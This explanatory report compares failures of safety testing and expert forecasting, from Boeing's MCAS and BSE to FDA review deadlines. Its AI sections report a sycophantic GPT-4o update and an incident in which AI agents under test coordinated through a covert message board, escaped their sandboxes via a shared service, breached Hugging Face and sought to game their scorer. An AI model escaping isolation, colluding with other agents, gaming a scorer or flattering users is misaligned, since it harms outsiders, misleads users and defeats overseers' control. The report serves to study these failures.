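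The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within a few seconds and counter it with a procedure they already knew. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the simulator trials had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor fault that would cause it. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the pilot's control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out what was wrong amid these warnings, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

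The assumption had some basis, because a different crew had handled the same fault on the same aircraft the day before the Lion Air crash. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. Some crews could react this way, but it was a mistake to assume that every crew would.

Some people at Boeing had seen signs of trouble with MCAS. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of the software in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015, an engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing then made the software more powerful in 2016, raising the maximum tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and extending its use to lower speeds.

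The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, was poorly placed to catch the problem. It delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer. They know the aircraft best, and their help lets the agency manage with far fewer engineers. The FAA delegated more of the work on the MAX as the project went on. An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete system in the documents it submitted, and many FAA engineers didn't know how much MCAS had changed. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the Boeing employees doing certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure. A government advisory committee nevertheless concluded in 2020 that delegation was effective and should continue.

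The FAA had another chance to act after the Lion Air crash. It estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened before Boeing finished that work.

Two of the four ways a failure can pass testing apply here. The danger appeared in conditions unlike the simulator trials, and people who noticed signs of it did not get the design changed. Boeing could have exposed the weakness with a handful of simulator sessions that included the sensor fault and all its alarms, so the size of the test program was not the problem. When the aircraft returned to service in late 2020, MCAS compared both sensors and could push the nose down only once each time the readings showed the nose was too high.

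### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

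OpenAI's automated tests of the update's abilities and behaviour had generally given good results. A small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some of them felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off. But they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

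OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its published rules for how models should behave discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Managers had to choose between good test results and the vague unease of some experts. They released the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

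The A/B test may have made things worse by appearing to provide independent confirmation. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings. Measuring approval can't reveal whether a model trained to win approval has become too eager to please. Only the expert testers were asked for a different kind of judgement.

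The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main training signal limiting sycophancy. It did not report an experiment in which it removed the changes one by one.

Experts noticed that something was wrong and managers overruled them, but the lack of a test for sycophancy matters just as much. Managers would have found a measured rise in sycophancy much harder to dismiss than the experts' feeling. OpenAI said that it would add such tests, treat faults in behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

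The fault became obvious within days of the model's release. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. A drug company could not reverse a mistake that quickly. Nobody has established how much harm the update did in the meantime. Reports that chatbot conversations had sent people "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on the episode, but it is difficult to tie such cases to one update that lasted only a few days.

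### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The test involved tens of thousands of AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks by operating software. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. To see the most that the models could do, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards used in its public products.

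OpenAI relied on isolation to keep the test safe. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer, with no direct connection to the internet or to agents working on other tasks. But the agents sometimes needed to install software, so they all had access to an internal service that supplied it. They used this service to leave messages for one another, and then exploited unknown weaknesses in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

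Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Some refused to join, and others continued after noting in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

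The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They had found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but had read that the scorer would check how they got the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test designers had not given agents a good way to stop when a task could not be done, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the message board.

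OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, describes several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not learn about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
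| 4–5 July | Agents' activity shut down the software service, and staff found that someone had gained full control of it | Staff took it offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents built a new message board and regained internet access | Testing continued |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led to a wider investigation, which linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI stopped the test and informed Hugging Face |

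Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The incident involved both a failure to foresee a risk and a decision to overrule a warning. OpenAI knew about the hazard of uncontrolled internet access and had built the sandbox to prevent it. It had not planned for agents on separate tasks to pool their discoveries, which let them achieve things that no single agent could. By 27 June, staff had seen the message board, so the failure to foresee the risk was no longer the main problem.

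The test conditions also differed from ordinary use, but here they made the test more dangerous than the product. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. This reduces the risk to customers, but a company can still endanger outsiders like Hugging Face by running a test long before it releases anything.

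The outside investigation had limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI conducted its own investigation, so the account of missed warnings comes almost entirely from the company. They also had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the records, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its judgements in drafting. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and should establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour.

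Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, harmed outsiders. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in a simulation, which exposed no real company to the danger. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

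### Mechanisms, rates and hindsight

Case reports are good evidence about how testing can fail. The best ones reproduce the failure in an experiment that other researchers can repeat, as NIBSC did when it showed that human cells reacted to TGN1412 and monkey cells did not. Explanations reconstructed from documents and interviews are weaker, because the people involved may misremember or have reasons to protect themselves. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

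Case reports can't show how often testing fails, because nobody holds an inquiry when a product works safely. They can also make warnings look more reliable than they are. In three of these four cases, someone inside the company saw a sign of trouble before the worst harm. Suppose a company makes 100 releases, its testers express unease about 30 of them, and four go badly wrong, three of them after a warning. An investigator who studies only the failures will find that testers gave a warning in three out of four cases, but only 3 of the 30 warnings, or 1 in 10, were followed by a serious failure.

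The manager should still take the warning seriously, because the chance of a failure without one is only 1 in 70. Whether it justifies cancelling a release depends on the downsides of delay and the harm a failure would do. Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate these odds for the GPT-4o update. The company had made five major updates to the model in about a year, but it has not reported how often testers felt an update was slightly off and it turned out to be fine.

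Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the evidence. In the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than the rest did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

The reaction to TGN1412 followed this pattern. HealthDay's *'Cytokine Storm' May Explain U.K. Clinical Trial Disaster* quotes a Nature reporter who wrote, within weeks of the trial, that "with hindsight, it might be no surprise" that such a drug could cause an uncontrolled immune reaction. But the drug had seemed safe at 500 times the human dose in animals with an identical target protein, and a competent reviewer could reasonably have found that reassuring.

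Hindsight can affect technical checks as well as opinions. OpenAI reports that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But while investigating the incident, the company had improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the estimate may be a better guide to how well they would catch a repeat of the attack than to how well they would have caught the original.

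Records written before the outcome are a partial remedy. By 2015, a Boeing engineer had asked in writing about the failure of a single sensor. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced the alert to the message board and discussed whether to stop the test. In both cases, investigators can fairly ask why nobody acted on what people already knew. For the London trial, nobody has produced a similar earlier record identifying the difference between human and monkey T cells. Scientists found that difference only because six men had fallen ill.

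## Expert forecasts and scientific consensus compared with outcomes

Some dangers are too serious to test for directly. For example, researchers would not feed suspect beef to volunteers and wait ten years to see who developed a fatal brain disease. Experts instead have to predict the harm from what they already know, and they have both missed real dangers and feared harmless things.

### Castle Bravo

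On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded an experimental thermonuclear device, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* (2020), but it produced 15. (One megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.)

The device's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers were counting on lithium-6, which a neutron turns into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that releases a lot of energy when it fuses. Lithium-6 made up 40% of the lithium, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and the designers assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would stay inert. But neutrons from the explosion also turned lithium-7 into tritium, as The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People* explains. The designers had overlooked this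 reaction, much as the mechanics in the fault-tree experiment failed to notice missing branches.

The experts did better on Castle Bravo's yield than this account suggests. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) draws on the records of the task force that ran the test. Eleven days before the test, the designers sent the task force an upper limit on the yield, which they did not expect the device to reach but wanted safety planners to allow for. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the designers thought the yield could reach 15 megatons. The task force's policy was to protect equipment against the most probable yield and people against the maximum. Its scientific commander, William Ogle, set aircraft distances by assuming an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives.

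Even so, about 665 islanders received too much radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened even at the predicted yield. A 7-megaton device in the same series produced a cloud of roughly the same height and width, and every Bikini test in the series left measurable contamination on Rongelap, one of the inhabited atolls. Officials had specifically discussed Rongelap at a briefing the night before and concluded that it was too far away for fallout to reach it at the expected wind speeds. The winds that mattered most blew within about 10 degrees of the forecast direction.

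So the mistake that harmed people was in the fallout prediction, and a correct calculation for lithium-7 would not have fixed it. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a US defence agency, so neither was independent. But their account hardly excuses the task force, since it implies that the islands would have been contaminated even if the test had gone to plan.

### BSE

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. A working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood reported in 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health. The main reason was that BSE resembled scrapie, a sheep disease, and people had eaten sheep with scrapie for more than two centuries without apparent harm.

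The working party added that the implications would be extremely serious if it was wrong, but ministers and officials emphasized the reassuring half of its conclusion much more. In 1990 a pet cat died of a similar disease. Vets had never seen scrapie spread to cats, which suggested that BSE might not behave like scrapie. On 20 March 1996, the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new disease has since killed 178 people in the UK.

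The BSE Inquiry (2000) found that the government sincerely believed the risk to people was remote and did not lie about it, and that it was preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. The government had introduced precautions in case BSE could infect people, but had not told the public, or those who had to carry out and enforce the precautions, about this possibility. Slaughterhouse workers will probably be less careful about removing cattle brains and spinal cords if they think the rule is a formality, so confidence in the forecast may have weakened the precautions meant to protect people if the forecast was wrong.

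After 1996, some forecasts of variant CJD overshot. In 2000, Ghani and colleagues at the University of Oxford calculated that the available data were consistent with anything from fewer than 100 cases to 136,000. The outcome was near the bottom of that range. The width of the range reflected how little anyone knew, but it left officials unable to judge how many patients to prepare for.

### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

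In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Colleagues pointed out that the bacterium involved, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut and might spread the viral genes. In 1974, Berg and ten other scientists called for a pause on certain experiments.

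About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They recommended matching containment to each experiment's estimated risk, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and postponing the most dangerous work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines based on these recommendations in 1976.

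Researchers could then test the main fear safely, because mice have their own tumour viruses. A team at the NIH put DNA from one of these viruses into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Mice that received bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. Given results like these and several years of work without incident, the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, and most experiments soon needed no special containment. Nobody has traced an epidemic or a cluster of cancers to this kind of research.

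The danger was therefore much smaller than scientists had feared in 1974. Berg and his colleagues had mostly said that nobody knew the risk, so their warning was not clearly a false alarm. Their caution delayed some research by a few years and made laboratories more expensive, but it did not stop the technology. The FDA approved insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982. However, the good safety record of ordinary laboratory strains is little evidence that it is safe to make a dangerous virus more transmissible.

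### A count of false alarms

Like investigations of failed products, famous cases can't show how often expert warnings are wrong. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner studied this more systematically in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

Hansen and Tickner drew on an earlier search of the literature and interviews with specialists, which had produced 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted against a supposed danger and later evidence showed that the action was unnecessary. Only four cases qualified:

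- the US response to swine flu in 1976;
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin;
- restrictions on food irradiation, as far as consumers' health was concerned;
- the response to southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease.

In the other 84 cases, the risk was real or still in dispute, regulators had never acted, critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or the action had replaced one risk with another.

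The swine flu case shows that acting on a false alarm can also injure people. The United States vaccinated about 45 million people against an epidemic that did not occur. The vaccine caused roughly one case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases in total.

BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'* summarised the agency's report as showing that scientists' early alarms about new technologies are "rarely false". The figure of 4 out of 88 doesn't show this, because the 88 were alleged false alarms, not a representative sample of warnings. To measure how often warnings are false, researchers would need to list all the warnings experts gave in some period, before anyone knew the outcomes, and track what happened after each one.

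Hansen and Tickner's criteria also lower the count of false alarms, because they exclude cases where there was no regulation. Most people would call it a false alarm if experts warned of a danger, regulators ignored them and no harm followed. Some of the disputed cases may also turn out to be false alarms. The review is better evidence that most of the examples of needless regulation offered by critics of precaution did not withstand scrutiny, even though those critics had every reason to look for clear ones.

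### When the safety argument is wrong

If an expert calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, that figure is right only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the expert may have used a flawed theory, modelled the problem badly or made a mistake in the calculation. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The full probability is then

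P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, the figure the expert provides. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in 1,000. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is about one in a million, or a thousand times the expert's figure.

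When the second term is this much larger, refining the calculation barely reduces the total risk. If the expert improved the estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. Finding and removing half of the possible flaws would cut it nearly in half. A second safety argument could help much more. If two arguments each had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million, and the total risk would fall to about two in a billion. In practice, experts trained in the same theories are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

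Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Some people feared that it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused collisions at least as energetic for billions of years, and the Earth and other bodies in space have survived. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists had not published odds for such a disaster, but that one of them, Mangano, mentioned probabilities below 10^-40 in a talk.

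No human argument is reliable enough to support a risk estimate as low as 10^-40 for the collider. Even if only one argument in a trillion were flawed, the chance of a flaw would be 10^28 times as large as the estimated risk. A disaster might still have been extremely unlikely even if the argument had a flaw, so this doesn't mean that the collider was dangerous. The collider has now run for years without harm, but that would be expected whether the risk was one in a million or 10^-40, so the outcome doesn't show which was closer.

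One can object that the last two numbers in the formula are guesses, so the table varies them while keeping the expert's figure at one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 900 million |

The results differ by a factor of almost a million, so people could choose numbers that made a project look intolerable or tolerable, depending on whether they wanted to stop it or go ahead.

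Some evidence supports the first guess. In 2007, Cokol and colleagues estimated that between 10,000 and 100,000 of 9.4 million scientific papers deserved retraction, or roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Safety reports may get more scrutiny than the average paper, but many flawed papers would never deserve retraction. The chance of disaster if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what people could still reasonably believe about the danger without the argument.

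*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the same objection by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. The paper argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to consider the possibility of a flaw, but it does not make the guesses accurate. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a reassuring estimate is more confident than the evidence justifies than for producing a better one.

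Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities of enormous harm always count, anyone could block almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers this objection irrelevant to the present debate about AI because the probabilities of disaster claimed there are far from tiny. But those probabilities are expert judgements, so it matters how well experts judge AI's risks.

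### Forecasts about AI and biological risk

Most forecasts of catastrophe can't be compared with an outcome, but forecasts of AI's abilities often can within a few years. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The survey asked about the risk that people would, deliberately or by accident, cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

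The median expert put this risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts thought no model would do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 outscored 94% of individual virologists on questions from their own specialities.

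Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk was already five times their baseline. But they gave the 1.5% figure when the capability seemed years away, and they may have assumed that a model with such a score would also be very useful in a laboratory. The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without AI, gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

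Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of that trial.

| Group | Predicted success with internet only | Predicted success with AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists know the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard basic techniques are for a beginner. However, there were only 17 of them, and their forecasts were not statistically significantly different from everyone else's.

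In one survey, experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, and in another they overestimated how much AI would help with laboratory work. A forecast of harm depends on both judgments, and errors in opposite directions could partly cancel out without anyone noticing. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a modest change that seems reasonable after one trial using models from mid-2025.

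Experts also expected safeguards to greatly reduce the risk. In the 2025 survey, the median estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Nobody has been able to check this prediction, and it assumes the safeguards work. The government investigators who posed as customers in 2026 took less than 12 hours to bypass the safeguards they encountered.

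### Where forecasters underestimated AI progress

Surveys covering a wider range of questions also found that AI often surprised forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute also runs a regular panel on AI, and reported a survey from late 2025 in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and one from April and May 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses forecasts from 421 people, many early in AI careers, who mostly expected rapid progress.

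| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 (2022 tournament) | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 (2022 tournament) | $4.50 per kg (superforecasters), $3.50 (experts) | $7.50 |
| Score on professional cybersecurity tasks, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 62% | 82% |
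| Score on very hard mathematics problems, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Score on very hard coding problems, 2026 (expert panel) | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (expert panel) | 3.4 hours of human work | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

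The olympiad result alone doesn't show that the superforecasters were wrong, because events with a 2.3% probability sometimes happen. But across four AI outcomes, they had assigned an average probability of only 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general.

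Some of the surprises are also less impressive than they look. A reader of the panel's report noted that the hard coding test had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The new model solved five, which is a real improvement, but a difference of three problems could make a forecast wrong by 19 percentage points.

Respondents to Epoch AI's survey predicted AI test scores fairly well, perhaps because they already expected rapid progress. They were worse at predicting real-world effects. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and it did. They misjudged the company's decision, but they didn't necessarily underestimate the danger, since OpenAI acted partly because it couldn't rule the danger out. They also expected 2% of Americans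 to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat simple formulas that assumed no change or extended the existing trend, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their beliefs about catastrophes by 2100, so nobody can yet use a good short-term record to decide whose long-term warnings to trust.

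A developer that underestimates AI progress and expects a dangerous ability in 2031 may have no test or safeguard for it if it arrives in 2025. Even perfect forecasts would not reveal unforeseen risks, because survey questions, like planted flaws, cover only what somebody has already imagined.

### Mirror life

Most molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA and RNA use right-handed ones. Chemists can make some mirror-image proteins and DNA, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium, in which all of these molecules would be reversed.

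In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should make a mirror cell without compelling evidence that it would be safe. They thought building one was at least ten years away. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself, so the warning came partly from people whose own research it could restrict.

They argue that immune systems, which recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, might fail to notice a mirror bacterium or break it down. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria would have trouble digesting it. It could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, and someone could engineer it to use common sugars too. It might then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and even a small release might spread through the environment,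 as with a gene drive.

Researchers can check some of these steps without building the organism. In mouse experiments, a mirror-image protein provoked little or no antibody response, and ordinary *E. coli* can grow on nutrients such as glycerol that have no handedness. The evidence is weaker for the later steps. A mirror bacterium might grow too slowly to compete, since many of the nutrients around it would have the wrong form, and animals have some defences that don't depend on a molecule's handedness. Tests on separate molecules can't show how these effects would combine in a living cell.

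The formula for flawed arguments also applies to warnings, but doubt affects them differently. Suppose an argument implies a 10% chance of catastrophe if someone releases a mirror bacterium, but there is a 50% chance that the argument is wrong and the danger is negligible. The risk is still 5%, which is enormous. The same 50% doubt about an argument that implied a one-in-a-billion risk would make that argument useless as reassurance. A warning can therefore justify caution even if it has a 50% chance of being wrong, provided that the danger is large and caution requires little sacrifice.

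At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed which mirror-life research should stop and which should continue. They disagreed largely about the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that makes proteins. It could make mirror-image drugs more cheaply, which may last longer because the body's enzymes can't easily digest them. It would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell. Some scientists want researchers to stop before building one of these ribosomes, while others think a complete mirror organism is so far off that restrictions now would sacrifice useful medicines for little extra safety.

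## Comparisons of testing arrangements by deadline, independence and monitoring

The same test can work better or worse depending on how much time the testers have, who employs them and how the product is monitored after release. Researchers can seldom study these differences with a controlled experiment, since governments don't randomly assign drugs to shorter or longer reviews. Most of the evidence comes from cases where the rules changed or similar products were treated differently.

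### Deadlines for drug reviewers

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA faced no time limit for deciding on a new drug. Congress then let the agency collect fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA had to decide on 90% of applications within 12 months, or within six months for drugs that were especially novel or might save lives. It could lose the fees if it missed the target. In 1997 Congress shortened the 12-month deadline to 10 months.

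The deadlines clearly affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month. For drugs with a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Drugs submitted before the deadlines existed show no such peak. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in month 12 under the original deadline and moved to month 10 when Congress moved the deadline, which is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadline.

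It is much less clear whether the hurried approvals were worse. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn raised the question in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008, and CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports their finding that approval was 3.4 times as likely in the two months before a deadline as at any other time. Drugs approved in those two months had four to five times the rate of later withdrawals or serious warnings. One of them was Vioxx, a painkiller that left the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

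The 2012 study repeated the comparison with 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a new boxed warning were 3.27 times as high. The study describes these odds ratios as ratios of probabilities, which exaggerates the difference when an event is common. If 10% of other drugs receive a boxed warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 implies about 27% for drugs approved near a deadline, not 33%. For withdrawals, which are rare, the two ratios are nearly equal.

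The FDA immediately disputed the 2008 study. The agency could not reproduce the study's numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, and one of its officials said that the agency makes most of its approvals on the deadline or shortly ahead of it. The agency's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among those drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug division, said the agency could always refuse a drug if it had doubts about safety. The Harvard team rechecked its work and stood by it.

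Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later challenged the 2012 study too, in *Time Enough for Safety*. They report that the study's data contained several clear errors and that it did not account for obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was one of the FDA officials who had disputed the earlier study, so neither side is neutral.

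Withdrawals are so rare that a statistically insignificant result doesn't show that deadlines are harmless. Suppose regulators approve 150 drugs just before a deadline and 150 at other times, and companies later withdraw six from the first group and two from the second. The rate is three times as high near the deadline, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. With a few hundred drugs, researchers can easily miss a real effect of that size, or find one that disappears after corrections to a handful of records.

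Drugs approved just before the deadline may have more problems because reviewers approve the obviously good drugs early and are left with the difficult ones. But the drugs that missed their deadlines were presumably difficult as well, and in the 2008 study they too had fewer problems than those approved just in time. This gives some support to the idea that rushing a review is harmful.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest, from records of the FDA's advisory committees, that deadlines cut into the last stage of a review, when officials settle the wording of warnings and plans for managing risks. If so, deadlines would mainly harm the handling of known hazards rather than the detection of new ones. More time at the end of a review would not have revealed a harm that the trials were too small to show.

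Mooghali and colleagues cite evidence that drugs approved through the FDA's faster routes later have more safety actions than drugs approved through the standard one. This comparison can't isolate the effect of speed, because the faster routes are for serious diseases and some accept weaker evidence.

### What delay costs

Longer testing also makes people wait longer for the product. The best-known attempt to measure the harm from this delay is Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He studied a 1962 law that required companies to prove that a new drug worked, gave the FDA control over clinical trials and removed the time limit on its decisions. Congress passed the law after the thalidomide disaster, although the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the older law.

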